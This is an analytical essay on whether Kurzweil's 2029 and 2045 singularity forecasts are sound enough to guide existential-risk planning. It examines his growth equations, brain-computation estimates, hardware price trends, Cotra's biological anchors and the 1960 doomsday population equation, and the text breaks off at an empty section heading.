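# Whether the Singularity and Its Predicted Dates Should Guide Existential Risk Planning

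## The singularity, existential risk and the decisions that depend on dates

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress and changes human life beyond recognition. The best-known dates come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at Google. He predicts human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. Critics have called the dates too optimistic and the event impossible. In 2026, the heads of a few AI companies announced that the singularity had already begun.

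Some people devote their careers or donations to lowering the chance of human extinction, and what they work on or fund depends partly on when they expect very capable machines. A funder who expects such machines in four years will back different projects from one who expects them in forty. Kurzweil's forecast should influence these choices only if it is sound both to infer the date from a historical trend and to base a plan on that date.

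### How the idea took shape

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's own, and the sentence does not mention computers or machine intelligence. Kurzweil later read it as claiming that progress is exponential, but accelerating progress need not be exponential. A falling stone, for example, accelerates while its speed increases at a constant rate.

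The idea that machines might improve themselves has a separate origin. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, followed by a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Later writers quote the version in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

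Good added that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge included this condition when he reproduced the passage in 1993, but the extract that opens a section of Kurzweil's 2005 book stops just before it. The extract therefore leaves out the part of the passage that bears on extinction.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word for the arrival of intelligence greater than our own. His 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all* (2026), compared that event to the centre of a black hole, where understanding fails. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". He thought the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause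 it. AI was one possible route, but he also considered that computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He argued that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of technical riches and no singularity, and he suspected that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that human extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening.

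In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that the pace of evolution, first biological and then technological, grows exponentially. In his account, humans merge with their machines rather than being left behind by them. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he made this merger the definition. He now uses the word for the event in which people add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their own brains and gain millions of times the computational power that biology gave them, which he still expects in 2045.

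Nothing becomes infinite in either book. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function's value grows without limit, as 1/x does near zero. Kurzweil says that he uses the term as a metaphor and that growth rates will stay finite. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper, makes the same criticism of the wider movement, because many of its members argue only for exponential growth, which also stays finite at any given date. The paper itself uses another definition, the moment when someone builds a machine that can redesign itself and the machine's intelligence begins to grow exponentially.

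### Three meanings and the evidence for each

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained about this confusion in a short essay (2007) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. He sorted the discussion into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
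| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can find ways to become smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

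Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Nobody can make that forecast if the strong event-horizon claim is true, and it underestimates the speed of progress if the strong explosion claim is true, because minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research.

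Kurzweil's favourite evidence is the falling price of computation. In his 2024 book, he estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. This is good evidence that one technology is accelerating, and it bears on when a machine might have enough hardware to match a human designer. It does not show what would happen next, which depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

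If that number is *k*, one improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. With *k* at 0.9, the series adds up to ten improvements in all. With *k* at 1.1, it keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone brings about 117. A century of falling computer prices is compatible with either value. Good's reasoning also doesn't require the smooth curve to continue. If chips stopped improving tomorrow and a research group then found a much better algorithm, his reasoning would still apply to the group's machine.

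The event-horizon claim needs evidence of its own, and in its strong form it looks overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates it by pointing out that to predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the chess computer, a person would have to play at its level. But a spectator who can't predict the next move can still bet sensibly on who will win. Similarly, we can know a fair amount about where a superior mind will end up without knowing in detail what it will do. And even if the future will be very strange, that is no reason to think it is close.

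Writers on the singularity combine these claims in different ways. The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who had co-edited a volume of essays for and against the idea, concluded that careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) also describes the views of a critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but sees no discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step need be no more important than earlier steps towards complex systems.

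Eden also distinguishes a singularity in which artificial minds overtake humanity, which writers usually present as a threat, from one in which humans enhance themselves, which they usually present as a triumph. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date for the second kind, in which people merge with machines. Somebody who fears losing control of machines should therefore care more about an earlier threshold, perhaps Kurzweil's own 2029 or the point at which AI systems can design their successors. Even then, a single year may mislead. Vinge, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), put Kurzweil's book among the "soft takeoff" scenarios, in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began and ended.

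### Existential risk and the terms of a forecast

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Permanence distinguishes existential catastrophes from other disasters. Even a pandemic that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed nobody. Vinge feared both kinds. Besides extinction, he imagined people living among superior minds much as animals now live among people.

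Concern about this risk developed alongside the idea of the singularity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says in its abstract that the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The abstract also says that later authors, including Kurzweil and Vinge, called Good's explosion "the Singularity". The distinctions are therefore hard to maintain, even for Yudkowsky, who drew them.

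Forecasters mostly prefer other terms to "singularity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work, though forecasters differ on what counts as a match; in 2005 Kurzweil's test was whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. It is best given as a probability distribution over years, with some chance left for "never", because a single year doesn't show how the probability is spread. Two forecasts might both give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, while one gives it a 5 per cent chance in the next five years and the other 25 per cent. Anyone worried about being unprepared has reason to treat those forecasts very differently.

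### What a date could change

The most obvious decision is whether to work on AI or on some other risk, such as pandemics or nuclear war. In 2025 a shorter timeline changed one organisation's plans. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, announced that it would put its proactive effort into the transition to AGI because it thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI within the next decade. The version that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the phrase "by 2030" but lists the same priorities, which suggests that the plan did not depend on the exact year. The group also based the plan on the size of the risks and on how few people were working to reduce them, and it had already ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years. The date changed how much other work it would do.

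A forum reader writing as untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to a broader focus if AI investment or benchmark results fell short of stated levels by 2030. The announcement's summary contained no such commitment. The request is fair, because an organisation that reorganises itself around a forecast should know what would make it change back.

Dates also affect which research is worth doing. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in late 2026 will finish in late 2031, about two years after Kurzweil expects human-level machines. If the student believes him, it makes more sense to test and repair the systems that companies are building now. If AGI is more likely to come in the 2060s, slow theoretical work has time to produce results, and hurried work on today's systems may be obsolete long before AGI arrives.

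Donors have a similar choice between spending and saving. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, an endowment doubles in a little over fourteen years, which is a reason to save when the critical period is distant and good projects are scarce. If that period arrives in year five, the foundation will have 28 per cent more money but may find no useful projects left to fund.

Governments and those who lobby them face a choice between emergency measures and lasting institutions. A legislature could quickly create a power to halt the training of a particular AI system. An international inspectorate takes much longer to establish because it needs trained staff and the trust of rival states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, opened in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear weapons. Campaigners have limited time and goodwill, so pressing for one may leave less for the other.

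An early date is not always a reason for caution. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he saw delay as the danger.

Disputes over Kurzweil's forecast tend to conflate three questions: whether the concept of a singularity is definite enough to prepare for, whether the dates are credible, and what a planner should do with an uncertain date. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others. Good was wrong to expect his machine in the twentieth century, but his argument about machines designing machines did not depend on that date. Kurzweil could be right about 2045 for reasons unconnected with the price of computation. A planner who rejected both the concept and the dates might still put a large share of effort into AI, since a system could do irreversible harm without setting off an intelligence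 explosion or arriving on schedule.

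## How Kurzweil gets from computer prices to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil bases both dates on the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars will buy. He gets 2029 by estimating when that number will match a human brain and how much longer the software will take. He gets 2045 by estimating when the computers produced in a single year will have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. These quantities are written as powers of ten, so 10¹⁶ is a one followed by sixteen zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten.

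### The law of accelerating returns as an equation

In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) derives his law for computers from two assumptions. The first is that the computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to engineers' knowledge of how to build computers, W. The second is that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. These assumptions give V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W and V both grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

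Kurzweil needs something faster, because he finds that the doubling time has been shrinking: about three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and one year by the time he wrote. He therefore adds money. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending, then the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He fits a curve of this doubly exponential kind to twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys, his formula is

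log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 1900 this gives one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion a second.

The assumption about knowledge is the doubtful one. The appendix contains no separate measure of knowledge, so the assumption can be tested only by checking whether the final formula fits past prices. Other assumptions could produce much the same curve over a single century. If each improvement in chips takes more research than the last, knowledge grows more slowly than the equation requires, and the doubling time may stop shrinking or start to lengthen.

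Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually reaches its limits. He counted five that computing had already used: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one approached its limits, another replaced it. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next and thought carbon nanotubes were the most promising option. The chips that AI companies buy today are still integrated circuits, so the trend since 2005 has depended on the fifth technology alone.

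### One brain for a thousand dollars

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from small regions whose work engineers have reproduced in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec studied the part of the retina that detects edges and motion. It makes about ten million detections a second, and Moravec estimated that a computer needs a hundred instructions for each, or a billion a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that part of the retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

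Lloyd Watts, who built software models of hearing, estimated that locating a sound takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is again about 10¹⁴. A simulation at the University of Texas needed 10⁸ calculations a second for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, which scales to 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil then adopts 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He acknowledges that copying a particular person's memories and personality might require simulating every connection between neurons, which would take about 10¹⁹.

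Kurzweil treats the agreement between these three estimates as corroboration, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because all three start from regions that handle sensation or movement and assume that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of computation per gram or per neuron. If planning or language takes far more, all three estimates are too low. They also assume that engineers can reproduce what a region does without copying how each cell does it. Kurzweil compares this to the pancreas, where a device can regulate insulin without simulating any islet cells and is easier to build than a full model of one. The assumption seems right for the retina, but nobody had shown that it holds for the regions that matter most to human-level intelligence.

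In the book's chart of computing prices, a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2025. Kurzweil brings this forward to about 2020 by counting specialised chips and the idle capacity of other people's computers on the internet. He thinks the chips could give a thousandfold gain on repetitive work. He then says the software will take about a decade longer, which puts a machine of human intelligence at around 2030. He expects computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s.

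Kurzweil reaches 2029 by calculating a date for the hardware and adding a decade for the software, but the decade is a guess. He argues that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that databases of scans double at about the same rate, and that working models of brain regions follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objected in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that this argument shows software developing fast "in some sense" without comparing it with hardware or measuring it in years. Ten years of doubling would give scanners a thousand times the resolution. Whether that is enough to extract the brain's methods depends on how much detail the task requires and how quickly neuroscientists can make sense of it, and Kurzweil had no measure of either.

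### From one brain to a billion times all of them

Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, or perhaps 10²⁰ with specialised chips and borrowed capacity. He expects the world to be spending a trillion dollars a year on computation by then, so each year's new machines would add between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second. The lower figure would match the capacity of all humanity, counted as ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He does not call this the singularity, because he thinks it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence.

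Kurzweil says that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars a year would buy a billion times as much, or 10³⁵. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is 10²⁶, and he sets the date of the Singularity at 2045 on that basis.

The multiplication is correct, but it does not explain why the threshold should be a billion. AI Impacts saw no reason why the events of the mid-2040s would transform human life but those of the early 2030s would not. If Kurzweil had set the threshold at parity with humanity, his figures would have put the singularity more than ten years earlier. The website for *The Singularity Is Near* instead describes the singularity as the time when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced humans cannot follow. The price of a calculation does not determine when that will begin.

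AI Impacts also noticed that the argument compares the computers made in one year with all living brains, when it should count all the computers in use. Correcting this would move the date by less than a year if production doubles every nine months, because all earlier machines together would add only about two-thirds to the latest year's output.

A larger problem is that the book's figures do not lie on one curve. The appendix formula reaches 10²⁶ only around 2049, and its value for 2045 is about forty times lower. A four-year difference matters little in a forecast of this kind. But going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months, and Kurzweil never claimed a rate like that. If the later figure includes the specialised chips and the earlier one is 10²⁰, the increase takes only twenty doublings, or one about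 every eight months.

Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on limiting the heat that computers produce. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Ordinary computers erase data as they work. If a $1,000 machine doing 10²⁶ calculations a second erased one bit per calculation, it would draw nearly 300 kilowatts. A year's production of these machines would draw about 290 terawatts, some fifteen times the power humanity now uses. Kurzweil discusses Landauer's result and relies on reversible computing, a way of calculating without erasing intermediate results. Researchers had demonstrated such circuits on a small scale, but his 2045 date requires factories to mass-produce them at the low prices he projects.

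### Why the growth rate matters more than the brain

Kurzweil argues that his date does not depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He says that a thousandfold underestimate would delay the singularity by only about eight years, a millionfold one by about fifteen, and a billionfold one by about twenty-one.

Kurzweil reasons correctly that a thousandfold error in the target shifts the date only by the time ten doublings take, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But ten doublings fit into eight years only if each takes under ten months. For the larger errors he considers, the later doublings have to be faster still. The rise from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ requires about 33 doublings, and the table shows how long they take at different rates.

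| Time per doubling | Where the rate comes from | Years from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ | Delay from a thousandfold error about the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Roughly what Kurzweil's 2045 requires | 22 | 7 |
| 1 year | His estimate of the rate in 2005 | 33 | 10 |
| 2 years | The pace usually associated with Moore's law | 66 | 20 |

Changing the doubling time from eight months to two years adds 44 years. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate adds seven years at the faster rate and twenty at the slower one. So Kurzweil is right that the brain estimate matters less than the growth rate, but his reassurance about it holds only if he is also right about that rate.

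Kurzweil was sometimes imprecise about that rate. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology doubles in power every year and would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years multiplies power by only about 34 million. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, or one every ten months on average, so the second claim assumes that the doubling speeds up.

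### What computing has cost since

Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that computation per dollar has grown 11,200-fold since 2005, which is about 13.5 doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. In 2005 he had given a doubling time of one year, and his appendix formula had implied growth of about 220,000-fold by 2023. By his own later figure, progress fell short by a factor of about twenty, but he kept his date.

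Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware and cost of AI, provides more direct measurements. It calculated the performance that buyers received for the average dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to the end of 2025. After inflation, performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Only the later part of the series roughly matches Kurzweil's rate.

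The longer record does not support that reading. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a little over five doublings in about nine years. In an older study of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. None of these series shows doubling times steadily shortening, as the law of accelerating returns predicts, although three years of data on AI chips are too few to rule it out.

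At the end of 2025, an average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Kurzweil's chart had 10¹⁶ by 2025, about a hundred times more. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counted peak performance and the price of the chip alone, which overstates what a dollar buys, and because Kurzweil's thousand dollars were worth perhaps two-thirds more than today's. Neither adjustment is close to a factor of a hundred. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2037 and 10²⁶ in the 2090s.

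Still, 9 × 10¹³ is almost exactly Moravec's estimate for a human brain. If we use his figure instead of Kurzweil's deliberately cautious one, the hardware for one brain already costs about a thousand dollars. The hardware date can therefore settle little, because the same chips are either on time or twelve years late, depending on which of two reasonable estimates we adopt.

Higher spending has partly made up for the slower fall in prices. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 39 billion dollars spent on AI chips in 2023 and 196 billion in 2025. Because the chips also improved, the computing power bought in a year grew about twelvefold. The chips sold in 2025 can perform roughly 1.5 × 10²² calculations a second, equal to 1.5 million brains at 10¹⁶ each. If annual purchases kept growing at that pace, they would match ten billion brains in about 2032, as Kurzweil predicted. But annual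 spending would by then have to reach some 60 trillion dollars, about half of what the world economy now produces. If spending levelled off at Kurzweil's figure of a trillion dollars, purchases would match ten billion brains in about 2043, near the date he gave for exceeding humanity's computing power a billion times over.

### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that cheaper hardware would not bring a singularity by 2045. Running existing software faster would not be enough, they wrote. A singularity would require far more capable software, which they thought depended on an understanding of human cognition that science had barely begun to acquire. The next month, Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the power Kurzweil attributes to a brain, but nobody had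 a program that would make it think like one. This did not contradict Kurzweil, who did not expect such software for many years, but it illustrates the distinction Allen and Greaves drew between faster hardware and better software.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three routes researchers might take: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045. Neuroscience advances irregularly, through unexpected discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and he saw no sign that it was accelerating exponentially. Duplicating a brain would take more than a scan, because a working copy also needs a model of how each part behaves. He thought AI research was far from building intelligence from scratch and not improving fast enough to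 get there.

All this rests on an objection that Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake", which bears directly on Kurzweil's missing decade. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer chip contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. If they are right, better scanners will not increase understanding proportionally, because each new level of detail is harder to explain than the last.

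Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title Allen had paraphrased. Allen had cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book to answer criticisms of that essay, including that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

The book answers these objections with mixed success. Kurzweil addresses complexity by observing that the human genome holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes of design information once repetition is removed. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one, so much of its structure must come from repeated patterns and from learning. This is a good argument against the idea that every structure needs its own theory. It is weaker as a forecast, because a short design can still take people a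 long time to understand, just as a short computer program can be very hard to follow.

Kurzweil concedes that software progress has a longer doubling time than hardware progress, but says that it is accelerating too. He points to AI techniques that had moved from research projects into search engines and games within a decade, and to faster algorithms for important problems. These examples show that software was improving, but not how much more improvement was needed.

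AI Impacts found that Allen had not supported his case well enough for anyone to evaluate it, and the criticism is fair. Allen argued that progress is slow and the goal is distant, but to show that researchers will miss a particular year, he needed to estimate how fast they are progressing and how far they have to go. He had neither estimate, and Kurzweil had only the first, for scanners and databases.

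### What language models show about the dispute

The most capable AI systems have since come from the approach that Allen considered remote. Engineers build a large language model from scratch by training an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple adjustable units, to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The network's design draws partly on early ideas about neurons, but engineers did not have to scan a brain to build it, and neuroscience is still far from a complete account of human thought.

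Allen was therefore right that detailed knowledge of the brain would not arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, but that knowledge turned out to matter less than either man expected. Allen underestimated AI research. He saw little sign of rapid improvement in 2011, but within about fifteen years programs were conversing on almost any subject and writing working software. His actual claim, that nobody will build human-level AI by 2045, could still be true.

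Kurzweil predicted that capable software would appear soon after sufficiently cheap hardware, and this prediction has held up better than his explanation for it. He expected brain scans to provide the link between the two, but training provided it instead. With enough computation, engineers can let a network find methods that they could not have written down themselves, so hardware helps to produce software more directly than he described. He deserves some credit because the 2005 book favours "self-organizing" techniques, including neural networks, over programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules, but his main plan was to copy the brain's principles of operation region by region.

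He also seems to have misjudged which of the two would improve faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles current and historical prices for running AI models on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. Epoch AI's figure for the yearly fall in the price of computation is a factor of about 1.5. Better chips therefore account for only a small part of the fall in the price of a given score, and the rest must have come from other sources, such as more efficient models and thinner profit margins. At these rates, the price of a given score halves every four to five months, while the price of computation halves every 1.7 years.

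A defender of the 2045 date could use this to answer the complaint about slow hardware, since the ten further powers of ten might take only ten to fifteen years if software gains count too. But the prices cover a short period, and they measure how quickly an ability gets cheaper after some model has it. Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Kurzweil also used 10³⁵ calculations a second to set the date, and cheaper repetition of known abilities is no substitute for that. The defender would need a new argument about how much intelligence a billionfold advantage represents once programs need less computation for the same work.

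### Biological anchors

Kurzweil also left out the computation needed for training. His 10¹⁶ is the computation needed to *run* a program equivalent to a brain. A neural network, such as a language model, first has to learn, and training a large one takes vastly more computation than any single use of it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made training computation central to a 2020 draft report that became known as "biological anchors". She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's.

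Cotra used several quantities from biology to estimate how much computation such a system might need for training. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, that is 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The estimates in between were for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and they varied with how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. She then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and the most that anyone would spend on training, and calculated the probability that a large enough training run would be affordable in each year.

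Cotra's method clearly improves on Kurzweil's. It replaces his single brain estimate with a probability distribution, treats software separately, with its own growth rate, and does not define the event by a billionfold margin. In 2020, her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The weakness Allen identified remains. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, a gap of more than 56 doublings. Biological evidence does not determine where in that range a designed system should fall, because evolution worked without engineers and children do not learn by predicting text. A forecaster therefore has to weight the anchors by judgement, and the resulting date partly reflects those weights.

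Cotra's other inputs are easier to check, and so far the rates she assumed look too slow. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, but Epoch AI measured a halving time of 1.7 years for AI chips. She also expected algorithmic progress to halve the training needed for a given result every two to three years. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell far faster, but they measured the price of using models, not training them, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the anchors stay fixed, faster rates bring the forecast date closer.

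The lowest anchor, however, may be too low. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the lifetime figure. The model was useful, but it did not bring about a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Either a network needs far more experience than a person does, or much of what makes a person capable is not captured by the amount of computation.

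## Other curves fitted to history and the dates they give

Kurzweil's formula for computer prices rises ever more steeply but stays finite in every year, and 2045 is when computing power passes a threshold he chose. Other authors have fitted history with formulas that reach infinity on a date determined by the fit. They have used world population, world economic output and lists of turning points since the Big Bang. Several of their dates fall between 2026 and 2052, but much of this agreement comes from shared data and from how they chose their events, so it is weaker independent support for Kurzweil than it appears.

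### Three laws of growth

Let N be the size of something that grows, such as a population, and t the time in years. In exponential growth, N rises by the same percentage every year:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N = N₀eʳᵗ

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises in proportion to N:

dN/dt = cN², which gives N = 1/(c(t₀ − t))

In logistic growth, the percentage falls as N approaches a ceiling, L:

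dN/dt = rN(1 − N/L), which gives N = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the year in which N reaches half the ceiling

Only the hyperbolic formula has a mathematical singularity. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that takes 25. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + … is 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. An exponential that takes 100 years to double also takes 100 years for every later doubling, so it remains finite at every date.

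Any power of N above 1 on the right-hand side, not just 2, makes N reach infinity at a finite date, while any power below 1 gives growth slower than exponential. Exponential growth requires a power of exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

These differences can be very hard to see in early data. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 2 per cent a year. The logistic has a ceiling of 100.

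| Years elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 45 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 200 | 36 | 55 | none: infinite at year 50 |
| 400 | 97 | 2,981 | none |

After ten years, the largest gap is under 3 per cent, less than the error in most historical estimates. The logistic and the exponential remain almost identical for far longer. A long record can rule out a simple exponential, but not a curve that has followed a hyperbola so far and is about to bend.

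### The doomsday equation

The best-known hyperbolic forecast comes from three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption in ecology that crowding slows a population's growth. They thought this might be wrong for people. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food and space, whereas people can form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Multiplying that rate by N gives

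dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), so N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ, with K = (k/a₀)ᵏ

Differentiating the second formula gives back the first, so the algebra is correct. They then fitted 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

The date, 2026.87, falls on 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The value printed for a₀, 5.5 × 10⁻¹², is too high, and the correct figure is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The error seems to come from dividing k by K without applying the exponent. It does not affect the population formula, which doesn't use a₀ directly.

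| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The formula gave a figure 7 or 8 per cent too low for 1960 and more than three times the actual population for 2020. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, a month before the predicted date.

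Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their extrapolation by saying that it went only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, since it added 68 years to about two thousand. But calendar time is a poor measure of how far they extrapolated, because their formula multiplies the population almost tenfold between 1958 and 2020, as much as in the six centuries before 1958. It then has the population double infinitely many times between 2020 and the date it predicts.

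Their two thousand years of data also did not fix the date to within decades, or even establish that there was one. The interactive chart in *End of the world in 2026?* lets a reader move doomsday to about 2100, change the exponent to 1.17 and still get a reasonably close fit. The same site's *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a logistic ceiling, and that version also fits.

### Why the fit broke

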